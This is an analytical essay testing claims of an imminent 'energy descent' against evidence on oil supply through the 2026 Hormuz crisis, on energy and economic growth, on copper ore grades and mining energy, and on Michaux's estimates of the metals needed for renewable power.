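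Biteau had cited statements about the three largest producers as evidence. Many American oil executives wrongly thought their country's output had peaked. Russia had announced that its output peaked in 2019. In February 2026 it was still below that level, at just under 10 million barrels a day, but sanctions, export quotas and Ukrainian attacks make it impossible to attribute the shortfall to geology. Saudi Arabia had announced a peak in 2027, a date that has not yet arrived.

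Some of the data fit Biteau's argument better. World supply now depends on rather few growing producers. Ovi calculates that the United States, Canada, Brazil, Guyana and Argentina together added an average of 1.15 million barrels a day each year between April 2020 and February 2026, half of it from the United States. Starting in April 2020, in the depths of the pandemic, exaggerates that rate. Output outside the United States also set a record in February 2026, but Ovi projects, using EIA forecasts, that it will be only 0.4 million barrels a day higher at the end of 2027.

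### The shock of 2026

In late February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by blockading the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet from the Persian Gulf, through which about a fifth of the world's oil shipments had passed. Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, wrote that the crisis "dwarfs the scale of the oil shocks of the 1970s" (quoted in the Times of Israel, *Iran war sparked ‘largest threat’ to energy security in history*, 2026).

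World oil supply, broadly measured, had fallen to 95.1 million barrels a day by April, 12.8 million below February, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026). By November, the Gulf's losses had reached 2.8 billion barrels, equal to nearly four weeks of world consumption.

Producers had closed wells because tankers could not leave, and the oil was still in the ground, so this was not the start of Biteau's descent, though it might look like it on a production graph. Just before the war, the IEA expected supply to rise by 2.4 million barrels a day over the year, to 108.6 million, according to Shafaq News' *Global oil demand to rise 850 kb/d in 2026* (2026).

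The recovery also looks nothing like depletion, because exhausted oilfields would not recover within months of ships being able to reach them again. Interfax's *США улучшили прогноз падения мирового производства ЖУВ в 2026 г* (2026), a Russian summary of the EIA's October forecast, reports that Gulf producers were holding back 10.9 million barrels a day at the worst point in May and 4.8 million in September. The United Arab Emirates had been back at its February level since July. Saudi Arabia roughly halved its shortfall between August and September, while Iran's grew. WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reports that world supply was back to 105.4 million barrels a day by October, and that the IEA expected it to average 108.1 million in 2027.

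Depletion can indirectly make a war in the Gulf more damaging, because if people use up easy oil elsewhere, more of what remains lies around the Gulf. But the remedy for this is different from the remedy for empty fields. Companies are building or considering pipelines that could carry about 7 million barrels a day around the strait, for about $40 billion, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense* (2026). They would add about $2 to the cost of each barrel.

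### The outlook to 2040

Biteau's second forecast may well come true, though perhaps for a reason he did not expect. The middle scenario in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, is called stated policies and includes measures that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. In it, world oil demand rises from about 102 million barrels a day in 2025 to about 103 million by 2030, then falls to just over 101 million in 2035. The new edition adds a scenario in which importing countries react to the Hormuz crisis by electrifying faster. Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) reports that demand in this scenario falls to 97 million barrels a day by 2035 and 85 million by 2050, with electric vehicles alone displacing more than 11 million.

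A cautious IEA scenario includes only policies already in force. In the previous edition, it projected that oil demand would reach 105 million barrels a day by 2035 and 113 million by 2050, with oil above $100 a barrel by 2050 (S&P Global, *IEA sees global oil demand rising until 2050 under current policies*, 2025). Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that the main scenarios changed little in 2026 despite the war. None of them includes an industrial explosion, which could require much more oil to run a far larger stock of machines.

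If oil output declines before 2040, prices should help show whether the cause is falling demand or depletion. When buyers switch to electric cars, oil gets cheaper and producers leave some of it in the ground. Running out of good fields instead raises prices as output falls, which is the pattern the energy descent requires. In the stated-policies scenario, demand starts to fall because passenger cars burn less oil, although petrochemicals and aviation use more.

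The scenarios assume that investment in supply arrives, so they cannot show whether the oil would be available if people wanted it. Without that investment, the IEA warns, output from existing fields would fall by about 8 per cent a year, halving in a little over eight years. Ordinary drilling and maintenance slow this decline considerably, but the 2025 *Outlook* still estimated that offsetting declining fields and meeting rising demand would require 25 million barrels a day from new projects within a decade, almost twice the current output of the United States.

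These figures are the best evidence for the low-hanging-fruit principle in oil today, since the industry has to spend heavily just to keep production from falling. But they do not show that production is falling, and in the same 2025 report the IEA forecast a near-term surplus of more than 3 million barrels a day.

### Does growth depend on energy?

Even a lasting fall in oil supply would end growth only if the economy could not manage with less oil. Biteau describes the link between energy and gross domestic product (GDP) as very tight, which is true across countries. Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern (2016), in *Energy and Economic Growth*, compared 99 countries over four decades and found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person typically uses about 0.7 per cent more energy per person.

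Such a pattern could arise because energy makes people richer, or because richer people buy bigger houses and more flights. Economists have tried to separate the two with the Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another. In 1978, John and Arthur Kraft applied it to the United States from 1947 to 1974 and concluded that income drives energy use, not the reverse. Later studies have variously found that income drives energy use, that energy use drives income, that each drives the other, and that neither does.

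Biteau relies on work that finds that energy use affects GDP but not the reverse. Giraud and Kahraman (2014), in *How Dependent is Growth from Primary Energy?*, estimated that a 1 per cent change in energy use changes output by about 0.6 to 0.7 per cent. Standard economic theory implies a much smaller number, roughly equal to energy's share of total costs. If the energy supply fell by a tenth, output would fall by 6 to 7 per cent on Giraud and Kahraman's estimate. Under the standard theory, it would fall by less than 1 per cent if energy accounted for 8 per cent of GDP.

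Neither figure is reliable. The standard result holds for small changes in an economy that has had time to adjust, and a factory that loses power for a day loses far more than the price of the electricity. The high estimate may count some of the effect of income on energy as an effect of energy on income. In *Is There Genuine Granger Causality Between Energy Use and Output?*, Bruns, Gross and Stern (2014) pooled the results of many Granger tests and corrected for researchers' tendency to publish striking findings. They found no genuine effect in either direction across the literature as a whole, but a robust effect of output on energy use in studies that allowed for energy prices. The statistics therefore can't support a confident claim that causation runs only from energy to output. They don't prove that energy is unimportant either, since a Granger test measures prediction and businesses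 may order fuel before they expand.

The world economy has grown before while oil use fell. After the Iranian Revolution of 1979 and the start of the Iran-Iraq War, world oil consumption fell for four years, by around 10 per cent in all, according to Trend's *Oil demand decline in 2026 comparable to previous four largest shocks* (2026). World output still grew in those years, though slowly, and several countries had severe recessions. Power stations switched to coal, gas and nuclear energy, and cars became more efficient. Growth would be harder to sustain if total energy use fell, and the world economy has never been through a long fall of that kind.

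Some research also supports Biteau's claim that a recession follows when energy reaches about a tenth of GDP. Fizaine and Court used American data for 1960 to 2010 in *Energy expenditure, economic growth, and the minimum EROI of society* (2016), and estimated that the economy could not grow if it spent more than 11 per cent of GDP on energy. They calculated that this corresponded to a minimum EROI of about 11 for society as a whole. *Historical Oil Shocks* (2011), by James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, showed that a rise in the oil price accompanied all but one of the 11 American recessions since the Second World War.

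But the threshold depends on very few episodes, chiefly the oil shocks of the 1970s and the price spike of 2008, and other things went wrong each time. Central banks raised interest rates sharply after the 1979 shock, and in 2008 a housing bubble was already bursting. Fizaine and Court's longer series also shows that Americans spent a larger share of GDP on energy between 1850 and 1945 than in the postwar decades. Growth was slower then, but the United States still became the largest economy in the world. An economy can also change how much energy it uses per unit of output. If it needs half as much, the energy price at which spending reaches the threshold doubles.

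Spending on oil alone is far below a tenth of world output. At an illustrative price of $100 a barrel, the 102 million barrels a day the world is using in 2026 would cost about $3.7 trillion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of output. The price would have to exceed $300 for that spending to reach 10 per cent, though gas, coal and electricity bring total energy spending much closer to that level.

The 2026 shock has not been a clean test of the threshold either. TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026) reports that prices rose less than expected for a disruption of that size, because countries had ample stocks and released reserves, and Gulf exporters found other routes. By November, those buffers were running down. Birol said the global economy had shown "considerable resilience" but that the effects would deepen the longer the crisis lasted.

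Depletion also works more slowly than a blockade. Suppose energy's share of GDP doubles from 8 to 16 per cent over 40 years. The share left for everything else falls from 92 to 84 per cent, which lowers yearly growth by about 0.2 percentage points, for example from 2 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. Biteau's case for a lasting contraction, instead of just slower growth, depends on expensive energy preventing investment in its replacements, but the experience of 1979 to 1983 suggests that high prices can also encourage that investment.

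## Are ores getting worse faster than mining improves?

Unlike oil, metals are still there after they are used. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in wires, pipes and machines. But recycling supplies only about a third of the copper that industry uses each year. The rest comes from the ground, where miners have presumably taken the richest deposits first.

Copper is the usual test case because electrical equipment depends on it and its ore has become poorer. British mines in 1800 worked ore that was about 9 per cent copper. The world average was about 2 per cent in 1900, and *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) puts it at 0.58 per cent today. Ignoring losses, a tonne of copper took about 50 tonnes of ore in 1900 and takes about 170 now. Whether copper has become harder to produce depends on how much more efficiently miners now handle each tonne of rock.

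### How costs rise as grades fall

Most copper ore goes through the same steps. Miners blast the rock, haul it out and crush it, and a mill grinds it to a powder. The mill mixes the powder with water and chemicals that make the copper minerals cling to air bubbles and float off in a foam. The dried foam, called concentrate, is 20 to 30 per cent copper. A smelter melts the concentrate to remove sulphur, and a refinery purifies the metal with an electric current.

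The energy needed for a tonne of copper therefore has two parts:

*E* = *M*/(*G* × *R*) + *S*

Here *M* is the energy to mine and mill a tonne of ore, *G* the ore grade, *R* the share of the copper recovered in processing, and *S* the energy to smelt and refine a tonne of copper. Halving the grade doubles the first term but leaves *S* unchanged, because the mill turns rich and poor ore into much the same concentrate.

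The table breaks down the energy used to produce copper, in gigajoules per tonne of copper, based on operating data from eight mines run by Freeport-McMoRan, a large American copper company. The grinding row uses the middle of a range.

| Stage | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and crushing | 7.2 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| Grinding | 8.5 | 16.5 | 33.1 |
| Flotation and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
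| Smelting and refining | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Total | 34.9 | 53.3 | 89.4 |

The first halving of the ore grade raises the total by 53 per cent, and the second raises it by another 68 per cent. The percentage increase gets larger with each halving because mining and milling make up a growing share of the total.

Researchers often summarise the relationship as a power law, in which the energy needed per tonne of metal varies as *G*^(−*a*), where *G* is the ore grade. If *a* is 1, halving the grade doubles the energy. Fizaine and Court (2015), in *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion*, compared 34 metals and estimated *a* at 0.60 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78), which means that halving the grade raises energy use by about half. Their curve for copper alone has an exponent of 0.857, which implies a rise of about 80 per cent. The copper figure is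 more useful here because comparing different metals mixes the effect of grade with that of chemistry. Aluminium, for example, takes a great deal of energy to smelt however rich its ore is.

The energy needed for mining and milling can also rise faster than the amount of rock. Poorer ores often contain smaller grains of copper mineral, so the mill has to grind the rock more finely to free them. In company reports from 28 copper operations between 2003 and 2015, the formula that best fits the open pits suggests that a fall in ore grade from 1 to 0.5 per cent more than triples this energy, an average exponent of about 1.7.

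But that formula is a poor guide to very low grades. For a pit 300 metres deep with 0.3 per cent ore, it gives 255 gigajoules per tonne, more than two and a half times the highest figure reported for any open pit in the data. Operations that only leached their ore, by trickling acid through heaps of crushed rock, showed no significant link between grade and energy use. Rötzer and Schmidt (2020) add in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production* that analyses of company reports omit the energy used to make the chemicals that mines buy.

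### Copper since 1930

All these exponents compare ores while holding technology fixed. To find out whether mining methods had improved as fast as ores had worsened, Rötzer and Schmidt modelled average copper production in the 1930s, 1970s and 2010s, using the methods of each period. Their energy totals include the fuel that power stations burn to supply the mines, but leave out exploration and the making of trucks and buildings. Philibert and Arndt report their results.

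| Year | Average grade | Ore per tonne of copper, before losses | Energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1.7% | 59 tonnes | 70 GJ |
| 1970 | 1.3% | 77 tonnes | 53 GJ |
| 2010 | 0.7% | 143 tonnes | 69 GJ |

Until 1970, methods improved faster than the ore worsened. Open pits replaced many underground mines, and power stations got more electricity from each tonne of fuel. After 1970, the ore worsened faster than methods improved, and the energy used per tonne rose by 30 per cent.

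Philibert and Arndt emphasise that energy use ended almost where it started, and call the later increase slight. A forecast should probably give more weight to the later period. Even so, an increase of 30 per cent over 40 years is less than 0.7 per cent a year. If methods had not improved, the fall in grade would have raised energy use by about 70 per cent, assuming an exponent of 0.857.

The decline was faster in Chile, the largest producer. Calvo, Mudd and colleagues (2016) found in *Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining* that the average grade at copper mines fell by about 25 per cent in ten years. An earlier conference abstract by Calvo and colleagues identifies the mines as Chilean and the decade as 2003 to 2013. Energy use rose by 46 per cent and copper output by 30 per cent, so each tonne of copper took about 12 per cent more energy. If the average grade is representative,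 each tonne of copper also required a third more ore, which means miners used less energy per tonne of ore, but not by enough to offset the poorer grade. If energy per tonne of copper kept rising at that rate, it would double in about 60 years.

Mining methods cannot improve without limit. Philibert and Arndt cite an estimate that mining is on average about one-third efficient, and take this as a sign of ample room for improvement. By that estimate, even perfect equipment would need about a third of today's energy for each tonne of rock. That saving could offset a fall in ore grade from 0.58 to about 0.2 per cent, but any further fall would raise the energy needed per tonne of metal.

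Energy is only one of the costs of mining, so a mine can use more of it for each tonne of copper and still become cheaper to run. In Nordhaus's American figures, copper miners' output per hour grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, when energy use per tonne was probably rising.

### Why a falling grade is weak evidence of scarcity

Better mining methods lower the average grade by themselves. Companies decide what to mine by the cut-off grade, at which the copper in a tonne of rock just pays for processing it:

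cut-off grade = processing cost per tonne of ore / (copper price × *R*)

Suppose processing a tonne of rock costs $20, copper sells for $8,000 a tonne and all the copper is recovered. The cut-off, the lowest grade worth processing, is then 0.25 per cent. If new machinery halves the cost, the cut-off drops to 0.125 per cent, and rock that the mine used to dump becomes worth processing. The average grade of the ore falls even though copper has become cheaper to produce.

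In an earlier paper, *Decreasing Metal Ore Grades*, Rötzer and Schmidt (2018) argue that grades fell mostly because demand grew and improved methods made poor ore profitable. Early in the 20th century, flotation and very large open pits let companies work huge deposits that earlier miners had ignored, and prices fell along with grades.

Individual mines also get poorer with age. The International Copper Association, an industry body, says that companies commonly process richer ore early in a mine's life to improve the project's finances. At Highland Valley in Canada, the ore grade fell from 0.47 per cent in 1988 to 0.30 per cent in 2012. A country with many old mines can therefore have falling grades while good deposits elsewhere remain undeveloped.

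Ore grades could be falling because good ore is running out or because better methods have made poorer ore profitable to mine. Prices help to distinguish these explanations, since copper should get more expensive under the first and cheaper under the second.

### What prices show

In 2013 dollars, a tonne of copper cost about $8,000 in 1900 and $4,200 in the early 1920s. The price climbed to about $6,800 in the mid-1970s, then fell to $2,350 in 1999. Over the century, yearly output grew from half a million tonnes to more than 10 million. The real prices of most other metals also fell over the long run as production grew, whereas the depletion argument predicts rising prices.

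The past 25 years fit the argument better. Copper rose to $9,270 a tonne in 2011, again in 2013 dollars. In mid-2025, Philibert and Arndt gave a range of $8,000 to $11,000 in current dollars, about twice the level of the 1990s after inflation. In 2013 dollars, that is roughly $6,000 to $8,000, so copper cost about the same as in 1900 or somewhat less, although the ore was less than a third as rich. Poorer deposits are not necessarily the cause of the rise since 1999, because demand from China grew enormously and mining companies had invested little while prices were low.

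A famous bet over metal prices shows how much the choice of dates matters. In 1980 Julian Simon, an economist who expected raw materials to get cheaper, challenged Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted widespread famine. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost about 58 per cent of its real value.

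Simon was lucky with the timing, because metals were expensive when the bet began in 1980 and an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later tested the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about three in five. Ehrlich would also have easily won a bet on copper alone from 2000 to 2010.

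This is compatible with a long-run fall in prices, because a few steep drops can outweigh many decades of modest increases. But it makes the original bet poor evidence for either side, because over ten years, booms, recessions and past investment affect metal prices much more than the slow worsening of deposits does.

### Reserves have grown despite extraction

World copper reserves roughly tripled between the end of 1995 and the end of 2023, even though mines more than doubled their yearly output. The 1995 reserves were 325 million tonnes. With no additions, they would have lasted 31 years, until 2026, at that year's output of 10.5 million tonnes. Philibert and Arndt report that by the end of 2023 reserves had reached about 1 billion tonnes and yearly output 23 million. If output rose steadily in between, companies extracted about 470 million tonnes over the period, more than the entire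 1995 reserve.

Exploration and better methods explain part of the increase, but so do higher prices, which make poorer ore profitable enough to count as reserves. Copper's real price roughly doubled over the period, so the growth in reserves is not independent evidence that copper has stayed easy to obtain. It does show that much more metal becomes available at a higher price.

The US Geological Survey estimates that identified resources, including today's reserves, hold 1.5 billion tonnes of copper and that undiscovered deposits hold another 3.5 billion. These figures count the most important type of deposit only to a depth of one kilometre. If mine output doubled steadily by 2050, companies would extract about 900 million tonnes, slightly less than present reserves. Philibert and Arndt expect the average grade to fall only to about 0.53 per cent by then, so companies would have to move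 9 per cent more ore for each tonne of copper.

In another, much gloomier projection, people use up to 89 per cent of known copper resources by 2050. The two projections differ largely in their estimates of copper demand. Growth at takeoff speed would push demand above either estimate, so there might not be enough ore for an automated economy even if there is enough for an ordinary one.

### Skinner's barrier

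So far, the costs have changed smoothly with grade. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner proposed that they would jump at some point for scarce metals.

In ore, copper forms its own mineral grains, usually compounds with sulphur, and a mill can grind the rock and float those grains off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside silicate crystals. Grinding cannot free them, so a processor would have to break down the whole rock chemically. Skinner suggested that rock falls into two groups, a small one of ore and a vast one of common rock, with little in between. For copper, the boundary may lie at a grade of about 0.1 per cent. Below it, the energy needed to extract the metal might rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

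Auping (2014), in *Modelling the Skinner Thesis*, gives a much smaller figure, with common rock taking about ten times as much energy to process as ore of the same grade. Skinner's figure may be higher because it also includes the effect of lower grade. Fizaine and Court calculate that going from ore with 0.5 per cent copper to common rock with about 0.006 per cent would multiply energy use by about 44 from the lower grade alone. A further factor of ten for the chemistry would bring this to about 440, which is within Skinner's range.

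The chemistry is fairly secure. A US Geological Survey paper, *Long-term adequacy of metal resources* (1977), likewise warned that most metal in the crust may be locked in silicates and might take orders of magnitude more energy to recover. The gap between the two groups of rock is much less certain. As Auping recounts, Michael Gerst tested for it in 2008 using data on production and grades. The data fitted a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, but Gerst could not tell whether it was the whole distribution or just the smaller of two humps. Mining records cover rock that companies thought worth mining, so they include little data on the grades where the gap should be.

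Skinner's barrier might also slow the decline in grades for a while. Auping simulated copper supply under sixteen demand scenarios, and *Modelling the Skinner Thesis* reports that grades fell more slowly with two groups of rock than with one. One likely reason is that a separate group of ores has more of its copper at higher grades. Miners' costs would then stay moderate for longer but rise much more sharply afterwards.

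Today's average copper grade is almost six times the proposed boundary, and conventional milling probably becomes impractical at about 0.2 per cent, before grades fall to the boundary. The barrier therefore matters little for copper supply in the next few decades. It would matter for an economy many times larger than today's that still needed copper in the same proportion.

### Scarce metals and abundant ones

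Skinner's barrier does not apply to iron, aluminium or silicon, which make up a large part of ordinary rock. *The mineralogical barrier in space*, an article on mining beyond Earth, explains that samples of the crust, plotted by metal content, form one hump for iron and aluminium but two for metals such as copper and platinum. Where there is only one hump, miners who run out of the best ore can move to slightly poorer ore, which is usually more plentiful.

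Iron ore contains between 30 and 65 per cent iron, so the poorest ore requires only about twice as much rock per tonne of iron as the richest. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the crust. Its production mainly requires electricity, roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne for smelting alone, and using lower-grade ore barely changes that. Silicon is even more abundant, and producers make it from quartz.

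This matters because people use far more of the abundant metals. Producing metals took about a tenth of the world's primary energy in 2012, according to Fizaine and Court's figures. Steel took 6.5 per cent of world energy and aluminium 1.8 per cent, together about four-fifths of the energy used for metals. Copper took only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Even tripling the energy needed for each tonne of copper would add less than half a per cent to world energy demand at 2012 output.

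Fizaine and Court nevertheless suspect that worsening ores were an important reason why energy use in mining grew about twice as much as world energy use between 1973 and 2011. The statistics alone can't confirm this, because the world was also mining much more. Philibert and Arndt attribute most of the increase in energy used to produce metals and minerals over the past 20 years to inefficient iron and steel plants in fast-growing countries, and much less of it to declining ore grades.

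The stronger reason for concern is that people use scarce metals out of proportion to their abundance. Fizaine and Court calculated past extraction plus reserves as a share of the total amount of each metal in the top three kilometres of the continental crust. This share was higher for scarce metals such as copper, gold and nickel than for common ones, and it grew faster between 1996 and 2012. So depletion, where it occurs, will probably make particular metals expensive long before it affects most construction.

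The supply of some scarce metals also responds weakly to price because miners obtain them as by-products. About 71 per cent of silver comes from mines that mainly produce zinc, lead, copper or gold, and only one mine in the world, in Morocco, primarily mines cobalt. If cobalt doubles in price, a copper company may recover more of it from the same ore, but it will not necessarily open another copper mine.

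### How long a new mine takes

A metal can be abundant underground and still be in short supply for years. Philibert and Arndt think the real risk to the energy transition is that mining grows slowly and that mining and refining are concentrated in a few countries. A new copper mine takes about 17 years from discovery to first production, somewhat longer than Biteau assumed for mines in general. Green, in *Three Non-Economic Challenges Facing the Renewable-Energy Transition*, cites International Energy Agency estimates of 13 to 18 years for nickel and 6 to 9 for lithium.

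Construction takes up a small part of this time. For large mines that opened between 2010 and 2019, the agency's averages are about 12.5 years for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for construction planning, and 2.6 years for building the mine and starting production. During the first stage, a company drills to map the ore, tests how much metal a mill can recover, and works out whether the mine would be profitable. It also needs a qualified geologist to confirm the reserves, which affect how much money it can raise. Permitting isn't listed separately because it overlaps with the studies and the planning. Some of the time is spent waiting, since an owner may leave a marginal deposit undeveloped until the price rises.

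Robots working day and night could shorten drilling and construction, and AI could speed up the studies. Neither would necessarily shorten a public inquiry or a lawsuit, so a government that sped up approvals might save more time than better machines would. After a sudden rise in demand, the first extra copper could arrive in less than 17 years because companies can expand existing mines. Geologists have also found the deposits that make up the 1.5 billion tonnes of identified resources, so part of the exploration is already done for many of them.

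## Can renewable power replace fossil fuels fast enough?

The slow expansion of mining matters most if the world has to replace its energy system quickly. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. If their output began to fall, most of the replacement would have to come from solar panels, wind turbines and batteries.

Biteau doubts that renewable power can grow in time. He argues that past energy transitions were slow, that making the equipment takes fossil fuels, and that the equipment needs scarce metals, wears out within about 30 years and returns less energy than oil once did. Between 2009 and 2019, renewable energy grew by almost 5 per cent a year and fossil fuel use by 1.7 per cent, but fossil fuels added more energy because they started from a much larger base.

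### Michaux's estimate of the metals

Biteau took much of this case from Simon Michaux, a minerals researcher at the Geological Survey of Finland (GTK). In *Assessment of the Extra Capacity Required of Alternative Energy Electrical Power Systems*, Michaux (2021) calculated what it would take to run the world's vehicles, power stations, heating and steelworks, as they stood in 2018, without fossil fuels. The requirements included 1.39 billion electric vehicles and about 37,700 terawatt-hours (TWh) of extra electricity a year, four times what all non-fossil power stations then produced.

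Because solar and wind output varies, Michaux added electricity storage. He assumed that lithium-ion batteries would store four weeks of solar and wind output to get the northern hemisphere through winter. Together with the vehicle batteries, they would weigh 2.78 billion tonnes. World reserves would cover only 23 per cent of the lithium needed, 21 per cent of the nickel and 9 per cent of the cobalt.

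The vehicle batteries make up only about a tenth of that weight. On their own they would take 44 per cent of lithium and 48 per cent of nickel reserves, but cobalt would run short.

*Estimation of the quantity of metals to phase out fossil fuels* (Michaux, 2024) repeats the calculation with four sizes of battery storage. The totals below include the metals for vehicles, solar panels and wind turbines as well as storage.

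| Storage | Energy stored | Copper needed (million tonnes) | Lithium needed (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 26 TWh | 284 | 31 |
| 48 hours plus 10% | 226 TWh | 697 | 119 |
| 28 days | 2,876 TWh | 6,165 | 1,275 |
| 12 weeks | 8,629 TWh | 18,033 | 3,784 |
| *World reserves* | | *880* | *22* |
| *World resources* | | *2,100* | *89* |

Increasing storage from six hours to 28 days multiplies the copper needed by 22 and the lithium by 40. By Michaux's own figures, demand with six hours of storage exceeds reserves only for lithium and cobalt, and stays well within resources for both. This contradicts his conclusion that reserves of copper, nickel, lithium, cobalt, graphite and vanadium all fall short however much storage is built.

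Michaux agrees that the size of the store affects the result more than any other assumption. He thinks the right size is probably between 28 days and 12 weeks, but concedes that nobody has done the analysis needed to settle it. In GB News' *Net Zero 'must be scrapped' as there are not enough minerals*, however, he gives the copper requirement as 6.1 billion tonnes without qualification, although that figure assumes a 28-day store.

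### Does the world need a month of batteries?

A grid with more panels and turbines needs less storage to get through winter. Suppose a grid's solar panels meet only half of demand during the three darkest months. Storage would have to hold about 45 days of demand to fill the gap. With twice as many panels, the grid would meet demand even in those months, and storage would only have to cover nights and dull spells. Much of the summer output would be wasted unless a use were found for it, but panels are cheap enough that building extra ones can cost less than storing electricity for months. Age of Transformation's *Debating the transition* makes this objection to Michaux's estimate.

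*Wake up but for what* (2023), a critique on a Finnish energy blog, cites a US government laboratory's model of an American grid that gets 94 per cent of its electricity from renewables. The grid needs 6 TWh of batteries, which would last about six and a half hours at full power. Solar and wind supply 71 per cent of the electricity, and steadier sources such as hydropower presumably supply most of the rest. Such a grid would be harder to build in a country with few rivers and dark winters.

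Batteries are also a poor choice for storing electricity for long periods. Pumped hydropower, which pumps water uphill when electricity is plentiful and lets it run back through turbines later, uses very little scarce metal. Andrew Blakers, an engineer at the Australian National University, has mapped sites away from rivers that could together provide about 100 times the storage the world is likely to need.

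GTK, Michaux's employer, replied to the criticism of his work with *There Are Bottlenecks in Raw Materials Supply Chain*. It granted that the results depend greatly on the assumptions and that batteries are not the solution for long-term storage. The metal shortfall therefore shows that storing a month of power in batteries is a bad plan. When a commenter on the EA Forum raised similar objections with Biteau, he said they reduced his confidence in Michaux's figures.

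Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the finances of the energy transition, argued that Michaux had assumed types of battery that manufacturers were already abandoning. Even in the 2024 version, more than half the vehicle battery capacity contains nickel and cobalt. Only a sixth is lithium iron phosphate, which contains neither metal and had about half the electric car market by 2024. When Michaux assumes six hours of storage, vehicle batteries account for more than three-quarters of the nickel and cobalt in his totals, so changing their chemistry would remove most of the demand for both.

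Lithium iron phosphate batteries still contain lithium, but far less than the 474 grams per kilowatt-hour that Michaux allows. Storing one amp-hour of charge takes 0.26 grams of lithium, and a kilowatt-hour at 3.2 volts is about 310 amp-hours, so the theoretical minimum is about 81 grams. Real cells need somewhat more, perhaps 100 grams. At that rate, all the vehicles plus two days of storage would take about 29 million tonnes, a third of known resources. A month of storage would still take more than three times known resources.

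Sodium batteries could further reduce demand for minerals. Down To Earth's *Urgent need to reduce mineral demand and prioritise sustainable alternatives* describes scenarios prepared for Greenpeace in which these batteries cut the use of lithium, graphite and vanadium, particularly if they dominate the market after 2040.

### Mining for the transition

Carbon Tracker also observed that the minerals for the transition would weigh about 300 times less than the fossil fuels they replace. This ratio overstates the advantage of renewables, because it compares refined metal with raw fuel and leaves out the roughly 200 tonnes of rock that miners move for each tonne of copper.

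Fossil fuels still require more mining than low-carbon energy when waste rock is counted, though the gap is smaller. Ritchie, in *The low-carbon energy transition will need less mining than fossil fuels*, cites an estimate by the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of business and energy leaders, that the transition would generate 13 billion tonnes of waste rock in 2050. The world extracts about 15 billion tonnes of fossil fuels a year, not counting the rock removed to reach coal. Creutzig, Simoes and colleagues, in *Demand-side strategies key for mitigating material impacts of energy transitions*, also expect a clean energy system to need less mining overall.

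Individual metals could run short even if the total tonnage is sufficient. According to Sustainability by Numbers' *The world has enough minerals for low-carbon electricity*, building low-carbon power stations until 2050 would use less than 15 per cent of reserves for most materials, but 136 per cent for tellurium, which some thin solar panels contain. Manufacturers can avoid that problem by making silicon panels, as most already do.

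The limits on how fast metals can be mined are more serious. Supplying 29 million tonnes of lithium over 30 years would require nearly a million tonnes a year, about four times what mines produced in 2024. *Physical limits to net-zero* argues that climate models overlook how long new mines take, and that the delays could add 355 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, roughly nine years of present emissions. The extra carbon comes from people burning fossil fuels while they wait for metals, so the calculation assumes that those fuels are still available.

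### Energy returned by solar and wind

*A Bottom-up Insight Reveals*, GTK's announcement of Michaux's 2021 report, claims that society needs an energy source with an EROI of about 50, and adds that existing fossil fuels also fall short of this. But the present economy runs on those fuels, so it evidently does not need a ratio of 50. On the net energy cliff, lowering the ratio from 50 to 10 reduces the share of energy kept from 98 to 90 per cent.

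In 2010, Kubiszewski, Cleveland and Endres pooled estimates for 119 wind turbines and found an average EROI of about 25, or about 20 for turbines already in operation. A 2015 review by Bhandari and colleagues found average EROIs from about 9 to 34 for different types of solar panel. The energy payback time, or how long a system must run to produce the energy used to build it, was between one and four years.

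Ferroni and Hopkirk calculated in 2016 that solar panels in Switzerland return only 0.8 units of energy for each unit invested, which would mean they use more energy than they produce. Raugei and colleagues found errors and double counting in that work, and calculated a return of 7 to 10 units for the same conditions.

In its solar averages, the 2015 review counts each unit of electricity as the fuel a power station would have burned to make it. Counting only the electricity would reduce the averages to roughly 3 to 12. The higher figure of 18 that Gagnon and colleagues estimated for oil and gas in 2006 is not directly comparable, because it describes crude oil and gas at the well, before they are processed into usable fuel.

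For driving, a unit of electricity from a solar farm replaces about 3.6 units of energy in crude oil, because petrol engines lose most of their energy as heat. Refining and delivery leave about 83 of every 100 units of crude as petrol, and a typical engine turns a quarter of that into motion, or about 21 units. About 85 of every 100 units of solar electricity reach the car's battery, and the motor turns nine-tenths of that into motion, or about 76 units. Heat pumps have a similar advantage over gas boilers because they move heat into a building instead of making it.

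After accounting for these losses, Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues estimated in 2024 that fossil fuels return only about 3.5 units of useful energy, such as motion or heat, for each unit of energy invested. Renewable electricity needs an EROI of about 4.6 to match that. Wind easily exceeds this and solar usually does too, though batteries and extra power lines reduce the margin.

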